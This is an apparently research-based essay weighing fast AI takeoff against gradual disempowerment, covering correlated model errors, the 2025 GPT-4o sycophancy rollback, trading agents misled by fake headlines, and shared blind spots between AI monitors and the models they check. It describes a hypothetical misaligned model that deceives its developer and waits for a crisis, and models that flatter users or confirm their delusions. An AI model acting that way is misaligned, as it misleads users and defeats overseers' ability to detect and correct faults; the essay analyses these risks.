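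Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, but METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers.

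AI models also appear to perform worse on real research inside the companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of how long a task models could complete with 80% success against OpenAI's and Google's figures from real research. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than the tests.

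That is strong evidence that a 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do every 27-hour job. It's weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because AI can still greatly speed up some tasks that are too messy for it to do alone. The internal figures could also grow quickly from a low starting point, although Naam found that OpenAI's grew more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

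Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the "broad" abilities that most of the economy needs. If AI remains much better at checkable tasks, a narrow explosion might produce a system that is superhuman at programming and hacking but mediocre at running a ministry. Such a system could make some decisive attacks possible while doing little to replace officials and managers, whose work the diffuse route would have to automate before people lost most of their influence. If the system lacked judgement, it would also be worse at planning a takeover, which requires persuading people and adapting when plans go wrong.

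### Is one developer pulling away?

Faster progress creates a decisive strategic advantage only if somebody enters the takeoff with a lead and keeps it. Public results don't show any developer far ahead of all the others. An Anthropic model was the first to beat the easier of the AI Security Institute's two simulated networks, and OpenAI's Astra models were the first to beat the harder one. Because the tests were different, they don't measure the gap between the companies, but they show that more than one company has led in a dangerous skill.

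Some signs suggest that Anthropic could be moving ahead. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer in its analysis. That could mean Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals, but METR offered other explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

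Revenue is an indirect measure of one AI company's lead over another. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would have about three times the other's revenue after a year, and could spend the extra money on computers. But no company can grow tenfold a year for long, and higher revenue doesn't prove that a company's best model is better.

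The most important lead may be between models that the public can't see. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's sustained acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its earlier pace. If another company had made a similar jump in private, outsiders might not know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how late outsiders can learn of such progress. In November, METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

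The redactions suggest that Anthropic has knowledge its rivals lack, but they are little evidence of how large its lead is. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's revised argument depends on how much of a leader's progress comes from such private knowledge, and a company has good commercial reasons to keep secrets even if they put it only a few weeks ahead.

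A leader can also lose its advantage through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the finished model would immediately erase a lead in software, whether that lead was three months of progress or four years. The thief would still need enough computers to run the model at scale, so a lead in computing power would be harder to steal.

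Open-weight models also show how quickly abilities spread. The AI Security Institute found that they trail the leading models by less than a year on cyber tasks, which is too short a lead to rely on at today's pace. But if research became eight times as fast at the leading company and stayed the same elsewhere, that company would make as much software progress in six months as it now makes in four years. Today's short delay is therefore good evidence that no one has a decisive lead now, but it does little to rule out someone gaining one during a fast takeoff.

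When open-weight models are close behind the leading models, rivals and defenders are harder to overpower, but attackers get the same abilities. A short delay therefore makes one winner less likely, but it can add to the harm that builds up across many deployments.

### Less time to adapt

A fast takeoff would leave less time for gradual damage to build up before much more capable systems arrived, but it could also make the damage build up faster. The invented society that repaired 20% of its damage each year survived a 50-point shock because its damage had levelled off at 15 points. If faster progress raised new damage from 3 to 12 points a year without making any single deployment more harmful, and the repair rate stayed the same, total damage would approach 60 points. The same shock would then push the society past its collapse point of 100.

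AI might speed up repairs too. Chan and colleagues expect this to work best in mostly digital areas, such as computer security, where software can find a flaw and fix it at the same speed. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. A model that can design pathogens might also arrive before anyone has good safeguards against misuse.

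Narayanan and Kapoor's work on adoption gives a reason to expect less disruption. If organisations need years to change how they work, hospitals and ministries wouldn't change any faster even if new models arrived every week. Slow adoption would protect people from some of the damage, but it wouldn't slow down criminals or propagandists, who don't have to keep patients safe or satisfy auditors. It would also leave defenders with outdated tools when new kinds of attack appear.

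Slow adoption offers less protection against the loss of human influence if AI becomes able to do nearly all the work institutions depend on. Organisations would then face strong pressure to hand that work to AI, even if nobody had used the takeoff to seize power. Parliaments, courts and voters might have two or three years to decide which jobs, offices and weapons to give to AI, compared with the fifteen years that banks and ministries had in the story of gradual collapse.

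## Whether many deployments fail separately or together

Once banks, hospitals and ministries rely on AI, the damage from a fault depends on how many of their systems fail at the same time. If 10,000 deployments each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of 10 will fail each day, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the daily count stays close to 10, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. If a single shared fault causes every failure, all 10,000 deployments fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

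A country with enough engineers to handle 50 failures a day could cope with the independent failures indefinitely, but the shared fault would overwhelm it about once every three years. A hospital whose system is down can send patients to another hospital only if that hospital's system still works.

Even a weak correlation between failures makes the number of failures much more variable. If ρ is the correlation between any two deployments' failures, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 9,999ρ). At ρ = 0.01 that factor is about 10, so the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 32. Someone comparing two deployments would almost certainly miss a correlation that small. The extra variation could come from frequent bad days or from a very rare disaster, and the standard deviation doesn't distinguish between them.

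The failure of a widely used model can have features of both the decisive and diffuse routes, because the model is one system with many deployments. Suppose the developer sends out a faulty update, and hospitals, banks and power companies all stop working. One company's decision caused the failure, as on the decisive route, but the update would have done little harm if thousands of organisations hadn't come to depend on the model over the years, as on the diffuse route. This differs from the cascade Kasirzadeh describes, in which trouble has to spread from one cluster to the next, because a fault in a shared model is in every cluster from the start.

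### One update, 500 million users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

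The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept the flattery in check. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly violated the company's specification for its models.

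By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. That took about 24 hours. Because one company ran every copy, the fault reached everyone within two days, and OpenAI removed it within about five days of the start of the rollout.

This fault was easy to notice because users could see the flattery and complain about it. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready. Restoring it fixed the model but couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

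### Different models, similar mistakes

Organisations could protect themselves by buying from different developers if those developers' models went wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten possible answers, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

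In the 71-model comparison, models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

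Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People fall for the same trick questions too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers close to the right one, which could explain part of the pattern.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made some allowance for difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Measured against the majority view of 100 people, each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair in the whole test.

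The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, this made the nine-model panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.39). The panel got 72% of the pairs right, while independent judges with the same individual records would have got about 94%. Differences in difficulty between pairs explained only 7% of that shortfall, and no more than about a third in any of Kohli's tests with a finer measure of difficulty. About half the unanimous mistakes came from the models' shared tendency to label pairs as contradictions when most people did not.

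Comparing models in pairs can still miss the worst case, in which they all fail together. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with A and B wrong independently of each other. If C is wrong whenever exactly one of the others is, and right otherwise, the three are never all wrong at once. If C is instead wrong whenever A and B are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, all three are wrong at once a quarter of the time. In both cases, the errors of every pair of models have zero correlation.

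Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such hidden joint failures in 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, though even 3% is above the prediction. A few errors in the answer key could also explain some of the gap, since they would make every model appear wrong on the same problems.

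Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another, because a monitor can't flag an error that it makes too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false statement as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. With independent errors, both would accept 4% of them. At a correlation of 0.36 they both accept 9.8%, and at 0.26 they both accept 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each error rate to 15% does more, reducing the figure to 6.8%.

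Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models, using each model's internal activity to judge which statements it treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. A government that uses one company's AI to monitor another's should therefore care at least as much about the monitor's accuracy as about who made it.

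In all these experiments, every model gets the same question. A hospital and a bank normally give their AI systems different work, so their failures should be less correlated than in these tests. A war or a financial panic could change that by putting many systems in the same unfamiliar situation at once. The experiments also measure mistakes rather than goals, so they are only weak evidence that AI systems from different companies would all turn against their users, as some do in Christiano's "bang".

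### When every employer uses the same ranking

Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if the algorithm never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. They rank applicants using either separate human evaluators or a shared algorithm that is more accurate.

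If two firms use the same algorithm and it wrongly ranks an excellent applicant near the bottom, both miss her. If they evaluate applicants separately, the second firm could still spot her. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly general conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always some algorithm that each firm would prefer to use whatever the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. A nearly perfect algorithm would not cause this problem.

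The loss from sharing an algorithm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on it in a related model of hiring and concludes that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

The effects on individual applicants can be larger. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm used a language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%, though some of those applicants would have been unsuitable anyway. But when each person could accept only one job, applicants who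 found work got jobs they liked more if the firms shared a model, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from.

This kind of correlation is unlikely to cause a sudden collapse. But someone wrongly rejected by one employer can normally apply to another, and if employers use the same model, much of that protection is lost even if the average number of mistakes doesn't increase.

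### Shared news and interacting agents

Deployments can also fail together because they use the same information or respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It notes that most surveys of AI risk focus on individual systems. One of its case studies is collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, where the harm comes from how the algorithms respond to each other.

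Errors can spread even in a small team of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, because the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. Using the same model for every agent makes correction even harder, since the agents are likely to miss the same mistakes.

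Financial markets are useful for studying larger groups because researchers can compare prices with a known true value. Ross, So and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading situations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, then compared the remainders. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Seven models are a small sample, but the result is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found across hundreds of models.

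Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. With accurate information, prices followed the value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers next told every AI trader, in eight comments per round, that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The AI traders' similarity had steadied prices when the information was accurate, but with these comments it raised the average pricing error in an all-AI market to five to seven times the baseline.

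The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tricked three recent models from different companies more simply, with a single fake headline about a stock they held. All three sold everything. In a simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way caused a crash in every run. Without any fake news, 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

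Wang and Saxena argue that such trading agents are likely to act together because their builders copy a few published designs and use the same models and news feeds. A customer who chooses a different brand may therefore still depend on the same suppliers. By September 2026, more than 150,000 accounts at the broker Robinhood used AI agents. But the simulation can't show how many agents it would take to crash a real market, because a real market has far more money and many human buyers.

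Other experiments appear to conflict with these. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites work at the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. Both results can be true, because agents that never copy one another will still make the same trade if they receive the same news and interpret it the same way. The survey found no study that applied the usual measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, so the evidence still comes from simulations and laboratory markets.

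### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented real case is a market crash involving much simpler programs. It began at 2:32 p.m., according to the official US report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. A large investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume rose as prices fell, so the rule called for faster selling.

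Fast trading firms and other buyers absorbed the first contracts until they could take no more. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the firms acting as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45 buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. The disruption also spread to individual shares, because traders who bought the cheap futures sold shares to offset them. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

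No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The fastest traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and the selling program followed its rule. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a coding error, as Behnam notes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. An inspector could in principle have found that error in Knight's software, but could easily have missed the danger in 2010 by examining each program separately, because the danger came from how the programs interacted.

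The market recovered quickly. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. By 3:08 the futures were almost back where they had started. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, which were in 286 securities according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People didn't need to agree on the cause first. It was 2015 before prosecutors charged a trader with market manipulation that included placing misleading orders just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

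The market recovered because the pause worked independently of the trading programs, and because the companies whose shares had crashed were still worth about as much as before. Exchanges can also cancel trades, but a missile launch or the deaths in a long blackout can't be undone. The flash crash is therefore better evidence of how quickly a failure can spread than of whether society would recover from a worse one.

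### Can one repair fix everything?

OpenAI's rollback supports an argument for shared models. When thousands of organisations use the same system, one complaint can lead to a repair for all of them, whereas with different systems each organisation would have to find and fix its own faults.

In the example of 10,000 deployments, both versions produce about 10,000 failures in 1,000 days. If local engineers need ten days to repair each independent failure, while a developer can repair a shared model in one day, the independent failures cause about 100,000 days of lost service in total and the shared fault causes about 10,000. Assuming each lost day does the same harm, faster repair means that sharing a model causes a tenth of the harm.

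But losing every hospital for a day is much worse than losing one hospital for a day 10,000 times over. Suppose the daily harm grows with the square of the number of systems that are down. With independent failures, about 100 systems are down at any time, which causes roughly 10,000 units of harm a day and 10 million over the whole period. The shared fault causes 100 million units in its one day. Under this assumption, sharing a model causes ten times as much harm, even though the repair is ten times as fast.

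A quick repair also depends on having something safe to switch to. OpenAI could restore an older version because the fault was new. If a fault comes from training data or methods that all versions share, the older version will have it too, and the studies of shared mistakes suggest that a competitor's model might also have it. Even with a good version available, OpenAI spread its rollback over a day to avoid causing new problems.

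With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Thousands of organisations could then have the same fault, and each would have to repair it separately, as if they had used different models.

Controls outside the model can limit damage while people work on a repair. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, automatic trading halts and firm limits on losses prevented the extra damage from the AI agents, as long as these controls didn't depend on the model's own decisions. The pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in the 300 runs with a fake headline, so this safeguard may not be enough. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off their AI models or a procedure for reporting the models' failures.

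A central repair would be least reliable against a model that deliberately deceives its developer. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days, but a misaligned model waiting for a crisis would give its developer no reason to replace it. If thousands of organisations used that model, every copy could act at once, and the developer might learn of the fault only after losing the ability to send out a repair.

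## Whether societies notice and repair gradual harm

A developer can sometimes fix a faulty model in a day by restoring an older version, but societies usually take much longer to recover from gradual harm. If voters stop trusting the news, or officials forget how to do work they have handed to AI, rebuilding that trust or skill may take years, and companies will keep releasing new AI products in the meantime.

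### A model of damage and repair

In the earlier example, a sudden shock pushed a society to 100 points of damage, where it collapsed. In a monthly version of that model, also with invented numbers, a society can break down without a shock if repair doesn't keep up. If AI deployments add an amount a of damage each month and people repair a fraction r of the existing damage, the total levels off at a/r, where monthly repairs equal new damage. With a at 1 point and r at 10%, that total is 10 points. In this version, the society breaks down if damage passes 15 points.

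If deployments start to add 2 points a month while r stays at 10%, damage rises toward 20 points and after n months is 20 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ. It reaches 14.7 points after six months and 15.2 after seven, so the society breaks down in the seventh month. The table compares this with other changes, all starting from 10 points of damage.

| New damage each month (a) | Share repaired each month (r) | Damage heads for | Damage passes 15 |
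|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | never |
| 2 | 10% | 20 | in month 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | in month 14 |
| 2 | 20% | 10 | never |

Halving the rate of repair is eventually as dangerous as doubling the new damage, though the harm takes twice as long to develop. A society can withstand twice as much new damage if it repairs twice as fast, but it has to speed up in time. If people double the rate of repair after six months, damage falls back towards 10, but if they wait seven months, it is too late.

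Societies might not notice the danger in time. Damage rises by 1 point in the first month but by only about half a point in the seventh, so someone watching the monthly figures could think the society was stabilising just before it broke down.

The model represents very different harms as one quantity, and it fits a sudden collapse better than a slow loss of influence. For a loss of influence, 15 points would be the level beyond which people could no longer regain it. Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and their critics could probably all accept the model on those terms, but they disagree about whether r will keep pace with a.

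### Why slow harm is easy to miss

People can't repair damage they haven't noticed, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why they might overlook gradual harm from AI. Such harm is harder to point to than a pandemic, because nobody can name the day on which a chatbot user became less willing to consider other views. Its causes are also hard to establish. If someone grows lonelier while using an AI companion, the companion may be making the loneliness worse, or the loneliness may be why they use it. Researchers also have to decide what to measure and for how long, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority.

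Testers often check a model's answers one at a time. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a tester who read it alone would approve it. But over many conversations, the replies keep confirming the user's suspicion. Li and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate such harm "trajectory neglect".

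The comparison with social media comes from research on feeds. A feed can give people a narrow view of the world without showing them a single post that breaks the rules. In one study, users who got approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. A chatbot could strengthen this kind of loop because it can write a new answer to the user's latest objection, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. A chatbot with memory can also use what someone said about a divorce when giving advice about money.

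Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, and the evidence is mixed even for social media. Heavier use is associated with feeling better in some adolescents, feeling worse in others, and little difference in the rest. A four-week randomised trial found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it compared. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been struggling already. In a three-week study of flattering AI, people came to find human company less satisfying. None of these studies lasted long enough to show much about harm that builds up over years.

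Social media is also a discouraging example of how slowly societies respond. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and the first national ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in Australia, took effect in December 2025. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms did in that time. Governments may have had little to repair, but if the harm was large, they took nineteen years to start repairing it.

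### Signs of harm in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs that people were losing their independence. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, by whether each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude agreed with users that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Where value judgements were at risk, users let Claude decide whether a partner was abusive or whether they had behaved well themselves. Where actions were at risk, users asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged.

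Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were less common, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

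These figures measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had written. The true rates are probably higher, since many people with regrets would never return to say so.

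Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Claude may have become riskier, or users more dependent on it. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. If better models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes would make up less of the sample, which could also have caused the rise. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, since the risk also rose within those topics.

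Users gave the risky conversations more thumbs up than average. Companies use ratings to find faults and sometimes to train their models, as OpenAI did before the flattering GPT-4o update, so if people like the conversations that mislead them, their ratings will hide the problem. Ratings were well below average when a transcript showed that someone had acted against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, apparently because users recognise a message they regret more easily than a delusion they still hold.

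An observational study like this can't show what would have happened without Claude. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may have believed in it before the first message, and might otherwise have found support in an online forum. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone for months, as a test of gradual harm would require. Claude models classified the conversations, and their ratings were nearly always within one step of a person's on a four-step scale, which is accurate enough to find patterns but not to give precise rates.

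Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but their study doesn't test that paper's main claim, because people could keep their own beliefs and values and still lose their jobs and influence. The study is better evidence about whether people notice harm, and it suggests that they won't complain about some kinds.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risks worse. They leave out protest, conflict and organised opposition, which could slow or reverse the damage, so the people in them look on as society slides towards catastrophe. He traces this omission to technological determinism, the habit of treating technology as a force that develops by its own logic while people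 merely adapt to it.

Workers have often resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has begun on a small scale. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand protection from AI, and activists have since gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička expects more resistance, especially if anger over lost jobs combines with anger over surveillance. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

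People also act on their beliefs about a technology, even when they are wrong. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs that really came from bad management, the blame can still start a movement. Jedlička concludes that upheaval could come before very powerful AI exists, just because people expect it. He calls this a "social singularity", and it could lead governments to stop the development of the systems people feared.

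Jedlička doesn't expect everyone to take the same side. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would have reasons to defend AI, as would people attached to AI companions. Those who had lost work or felt that AI was controlling them might form a movement against it. Responses would also differ between countries, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies. Early choices can also be hard to undo, as with the 1846 British law that set the width of the country's railway tracks. He therefore expects AI to take different paths in different places, with sudden turns, and thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

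Jedlička's charge that the scenarios contain only harmful feedback is overstated. In Kasirzadeh's account, societies partly recover after each disruption, citizens resist surveillance, and people riot when the power fails. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. He is more justified in complaining that neither account works out how strong the opposition might be or what it might achieve.

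People can also fight back without repairing the damage. In the simple model, a protest raises r if it leads to better laws but raises a if it leads to civil war. In Kasirzadeh's surveillance example, resistance makes things worse. The Luddites noticed the harm early and fought hard, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use.

Jedlička accepts much of this. He writes that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades, and that past success in escaping technological traps doesn't guarantee success against AI more intelligent than people. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. This makes his view hard to test, because a revolution, a crushed revolt and a long quiet decline would all fit it. He gives good reasons to consider more possible futures, but not to be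 confident that societies will repair damage as fast as it occurs.

### Would resistance still work?

Kulveit and colleagues' paper predates Jedlička's critique but contains a possible answer to it. They argue that AI would weaken the means people use to resist. Employers could replace strikers with AI, and people with less income could do less harm to a company by boycotting it. A government with AI surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on officials. Culture could also change too fast for societies to develop "antibodies" against harmful ideas, which is the paper's term for resistance built up through experience.

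*Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (2026) isn't about AI, but it supports part of this argument with a model of strikes during which some work continues. The continuing work discourages people from joining the strike, but it also makes the institution less eager to respond because the strike is less disruptive. If the second effect is strong enough, the conflict lasts longer. A hospital that used AI to stay half open might therefore face longer strikes without having to concede more.

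The evidence on protest is harder to interpret. In 2024 a student-led uprising brought down Bangladesh's government. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) finds that by the final phase, repression had apparently stopped deterring people and was provoking more resistance. This supports Jedlička, since a crackdown made the opposition stronger. But the government fell partly because the army was unwilling to fire on protesters. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this kind of human refusal, and no uprising has yet faced a largely automated security force.

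Surveillance might also stop people from protesting. In the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), people weigh their wish to speak out against the risk of punishment. Better surveillance leads more of them to censor themselves, and a harsh enough policy can always silence everyone. The paper also describes real cases in which public backlash had some effect. It delayed Green Dam, a Chinese web-filtering program, in 2009, and more recently Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen. Both came back in modified forms, and Microsoft made Recall optional, which was a real improvement for its critics.

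Most people resist in small ways. Social media users who dislike "slop", or low-quality AI content, have cancelled subscriptions, signed petitions and organised mass reporting, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). Such pressure can work when people see the problem and have an alternative. It helps much less against a welfare office's AI system, because claimants can't switch to another provider.

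People may also organise to keep a product that others consider harmful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned to get it back, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds that many users relied on the model for work or companionship, and that users who felt they had lost a choice tended to turn their complaints into claims about rights. A developer that tried to withdraw a model because people had become too dependent on it could meet the same opposition.

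### Will repair get faster or slower?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will keep up with gradual harm. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond once the danger was obvious, but people can learn about a gradual problem as it develops and use increasingly capable AI to help solve it. They would also have more reason to act as they lost more. Culture could partly correct itself, because people exploited by AI would visibly do badly and others would copy those doing well. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the companies, and governments could tax AI's earnings. The essay therefore argues that power is more likely to end up with a small group of people than with no people at all. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

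This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would retain any influence, but a weaker one to people who would be outside the small group. It also depends on people wanting to hear bad news. The essay describes a future in which most people choose AI that plays down the danger, and the high ratings for misleading conversations with Claude make that more plausible.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes another weakness in the optimistic case. People who accept that AI could weaken one institution often count on another to make up for the damage. They turn from the economy to the state, then to democratic culture, and back again. Each answer is reasonable alone, but AI could weaken all three at the same time.

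Repair could also slow because people forget how to do it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year as they rely more on AI. Suppose deployments in the simple model keep adding 1 point a month, but r starts at 10% and shrinks by 8% a year. The level at which damage would settle passes 15 in just under five years, and the damage itself passes 15 about a year later, even though new deployments do no more harm than before.

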